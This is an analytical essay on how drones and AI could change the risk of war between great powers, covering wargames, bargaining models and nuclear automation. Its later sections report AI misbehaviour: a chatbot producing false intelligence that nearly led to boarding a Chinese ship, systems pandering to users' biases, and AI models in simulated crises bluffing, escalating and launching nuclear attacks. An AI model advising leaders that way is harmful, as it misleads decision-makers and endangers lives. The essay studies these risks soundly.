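A government that sends machines to fight in place of soldiers can expect fewer military deaths and less public anger, which would narrow the bargaining range. If the political damage from soldiers' deaths made up half of each side's expected losses, using machines would halve the range, from 0.2 to 0.1 in the earlier example. The change matters much less between nuclear powers. If the risk of nuclear war adds another 0.2 to each side's expected losses, machines would narrow the range only from 0.6 to 0.5.

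Drones provide some evidence of what leaders do when no pilot is at risk. Many scholars think drones make governments readier to use force. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees, but argues that drones also make the resulting clashes less likely to escalate. He tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by giving teams of national security professionals an imaginary crisis and varying whether the other side had shot down a drone or an aircraft with people on board. He then checked the results with a survey experiment.

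None of the teams that had lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that had lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, a Boston University report on a talk. Chance is an unlikely explanation even if few teams took part. For example, if six teams had been split evenly between the two kinds of loss, and three had been bound to retaliate whatever they lost, the chance that those three were the ones with crewed aircraft would have been one in twenty. It is harder to know whether real leaders, who also have to consider voters and the enemy's next move, would show the same restraint.

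One real case partly supports the result. On 20 June 2019, when relations between Iran and the United States were already very tense, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large and expensive American surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. President Trump similarly said he had called off strikes that might have killed 150 people because they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But American forces had been preparing those strikes, and no team in the wargame proposed such a response after losing a drone.

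The wargame also tested only the loss of a drone, and a drone attack can be far more provocative. In January 2020 an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The overall risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a great power flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's coast. Each has a 1 percent chance of being shot down, and one shootdown in five leads to serious fighting. The risk of serious fighting is then about 2 percent a year. Now suppose the power flies 100 drone missions a year instead, each with a 2 percent chance of being shot down, and one shootdown in fifty leads to serious fighting. The risk rises to about 4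 percent. With 30 drone missions, it would fall to about 1.2 percent. Drones therefore reduce the danger only if governments don't respond to the lower risk by flying far more missions.

### Who would win?

An attack that is likely to fail is unattractive even if few soldiers would die in it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional war once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and targeting would make them easier to hit. Defenders might also use more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines. The evidence from drones is mixed, though. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus, but also helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances.

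Even if defenders have the advantage, rival governments may disagree about who would win, and Blainey considered such disagreement the main cause of war. Suppose two equally matched powers have each tested their own targeting software, know it works well and assume the other's is worse. If each gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, and so gives its rival 35 percent, their estimates of either side's chances differ by 30 percentage points. If each expects losses from war worth 10 percent of what is in dispute, they can't settle, because the gap between their estimates is larger than their combined losses of 20 percent. If the risk of nuclear war raised each side's expected losses to 30 percent, they could still settle, because only a gap of more than 60 points would then rule out a deal.

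Sarah Kreps worries that governments could make misjudgements like this in the uncertain period before AGI. Progress in AI depends on data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Commercial developers lead much of the work and may act in ways their governments did not intend. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives much sooner, the uncertain period will be shorter, but governments will have less time to agree on what to reveal.

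Kreps hopes that AGI will help governments forecast the results of their decisions. States, companies or coalitions would use common methods to run separate simulations, for example of how a blockade would affect politics in the target country. If their forecasts converged, rivals would be less likely to misread each other. Agreement about relative strength might even keep the peace when the forecast was wrong. In the bargaining model, if governments A and B both put A's chance of winning at 70 percent when it is actually lower, they can still find a deal, although B will concede more than it needed to.

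The forecasts may well not converge. A useful simulation needs honest information, and a government that hides its war plans from a rival would have to keep them out of any simulation it shared. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by revealing more than its rival, and that China might prefer secrecy. Fearon also doubts that anyone could tell whether an AGI's military forecasts were accurate, because there are no real test data for events such as a war between the United States and China. A government that disliked a forecast could therefore easily dismiss it.

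A different kind of uncertainty might make war less likely. Fearon thinks AGI would make it easier to break into an enemy's military computer systems. A government that feared such a break-in would be less confident that it could carry out any complex operation. He suggests this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had roughly equal abilities.

In the example of the two overconfident powers, suppose each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other has secretly compromised its systems, which would reduce its own chance of winning to 25 percent. Each now puts its overall chance of winning at 55 percent and its rival's at 45 percent. Their estimates differ by only 10 percentage points, so they can settle.

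Kreps and Fearon can both be right, because Kreps is concerned that governments will misjudge their rivals, while Fearon describes doubt about whether a government's own forces will work. That doubt restrains leaders only if they feel it, though, and some are overconfident about systems they have never used in a major war. Fearon also warns that the effect depends on symmetry. If one state could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could become much more dangerous, at least for a while. He does not know whether that is realistic.

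### Bad advice

Leaders may also use AI to assess a rival. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways existing AI could influence a decision to go to war. An automated defence system could take an action that amounts to starting a war, or a decision-support system could give predictions or recommendations to the people who decide. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. Systems that write like people may worsen this bias, because users may assume the system has weighed the evidence as a careful adviser would.

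American forces had a close call of this kind in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

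According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look reliable. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

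People made serious intelligence mistakes before chatbots existed, as they did about Iraq's weapons in 2003, but AI could make false alarms more common by letting analysts search much more widely. For example, one ship in 10,000 might carry parts for a nuclear weapon, and an AI tool might flag every such ship but also one innocent ship in 1,000. A search of 10,000 ships would then produce about ten false alarms for each real case. A flagged ship would have only about a 9 percent chance of carrying the parts, even though the tool was right about 99.9 percent of the ships it checked.

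One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China would still have had to choose to fight over a boarded ship. China did not go to war over the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or the spy plane collision in 2001. The false report is better evidence that AI can cause a dangerous incident between great powers than that it can cause a war.

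Even so, nuclear deterrence seems a weaker safeguard against bad advice from AI than against weapons that make force easier to use. Deterrence restrains leaders who understand what an attack would lead to, but an AI system could mislead them about what a rival has done or how that rival would respond. Brundage notes that current systems readily pander to their users' biases. If leaders on both sides of a dispute already hoped for a quick victory, such systems could make both more optimistic.

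According to Erskine and Miller, military contractors and a security consultancy have reportedly tested AI that predicts aggression by adversaries. An accurate warning could give a government time to reinforce a border or open negotiations, but a false one could lead it to attack preemptively, especially if the system could not explain its prediction and officials had little time to check it.

### Responses that don't wait for leaders

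A government may let machines respond on their own because people would be too slow. Erskine and Miller cite automated retaliation for cyberattacks and encounters between uncrewed submarines or aircraft that escalate unintentionally. If two such systems each treated the other's defensive moves as an attack, they could exchange fire before either government knew there was a dispute.

People sometimes catch false alarms before they escalate. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If a warning system produced one convincing false alarm every ten years and officers caught 99 out of 100, a mistaken launch would happen on average once in a thousand years, compared with once in ten years if the system could launch by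 itself.

Very few leaders would accept that risk unless they thought waiting was even more dangerous, so Horowitz (2026) expects the danger to depend mainly on second-strike capability. A state that is confident its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has time for people to check a warning, so it has less reason to automate its response than a state that expects to lose them within minutes. Germany faced a similar problem in July 1914, when a plan that depended on speed left it little time for diplomacy. Hiding and protecting nuclear weapons could therefore do more to prevent automated escalation than making the software more accurate.

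Automation could also strengthen deterrence. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader would have less chance to back down. An enemy that believed such a threat would be less likely to attack deliberately. But automation would also make it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm, which could increase the risk of accidental war.

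In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover conventional forces or cyberattacks, where governments have more reason to automate because a single mistake is less catastrophic.

Even if people make every final decision, AI may leave them less able to decide well. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that in a nuclear crisis, current systems could amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A president with ten minutes to decide and a hundred machine-written assessments to read may have little choice but to trust a machine's summary of them.

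### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what AI models do when they take the place of leaders. In the largest recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

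In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, without knowing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, so Payne could measure bluffing as well as escalation and the accuracy of predictions. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

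The models often escalated. In rare cases they launched large-scale nuclear attacks, and Payne found no sign that the taboo against using nuclear weapons restrained them. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none accommodated the opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure.

Deadlines made a large difference to which model won.

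| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The numbers are small and exclude games in which a model played against itself. But they fit Payne's observation that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A government that tested an AI adviser only in slow-moving exercises could therefore be badly misled about what the adviser would recommend in an emergency.

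The implications for real crises are less clear. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, whereas a real government can regard a crisis that both sides survive as a success. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

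Nobody has yet explained the aggression. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) call for research into the cause after running their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The cause might be the books and articles from which models learn about war, the way companies train the models, or the design of the games. If the design is to blame, the results are weak evidence of what a model would advise a real leader. If the cause is in the models, rival governments that use similar ones could receive similarly aggressive advice at the same time.

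All of Payne's games also begin with a crisis already under way, so they are better evidence about escalation than about why crises start. Escalation can still lead to war, as in 1914, when decisions made during a crisis turned a local quarrel into a world war. But the likelihood of war also depends on how often crises occur, and AI could change that too. Suppose two great powers have a crisis every five years on average, and one crisis in twenty leads to war. The risk of war is then about 1 percent a year. If AI advice doubled the chance that a crisis led to war, the risk would rise to 2 percent. But if better intelligence also cut the number of crises to a third, the risk would fall to about 0.7 percent.
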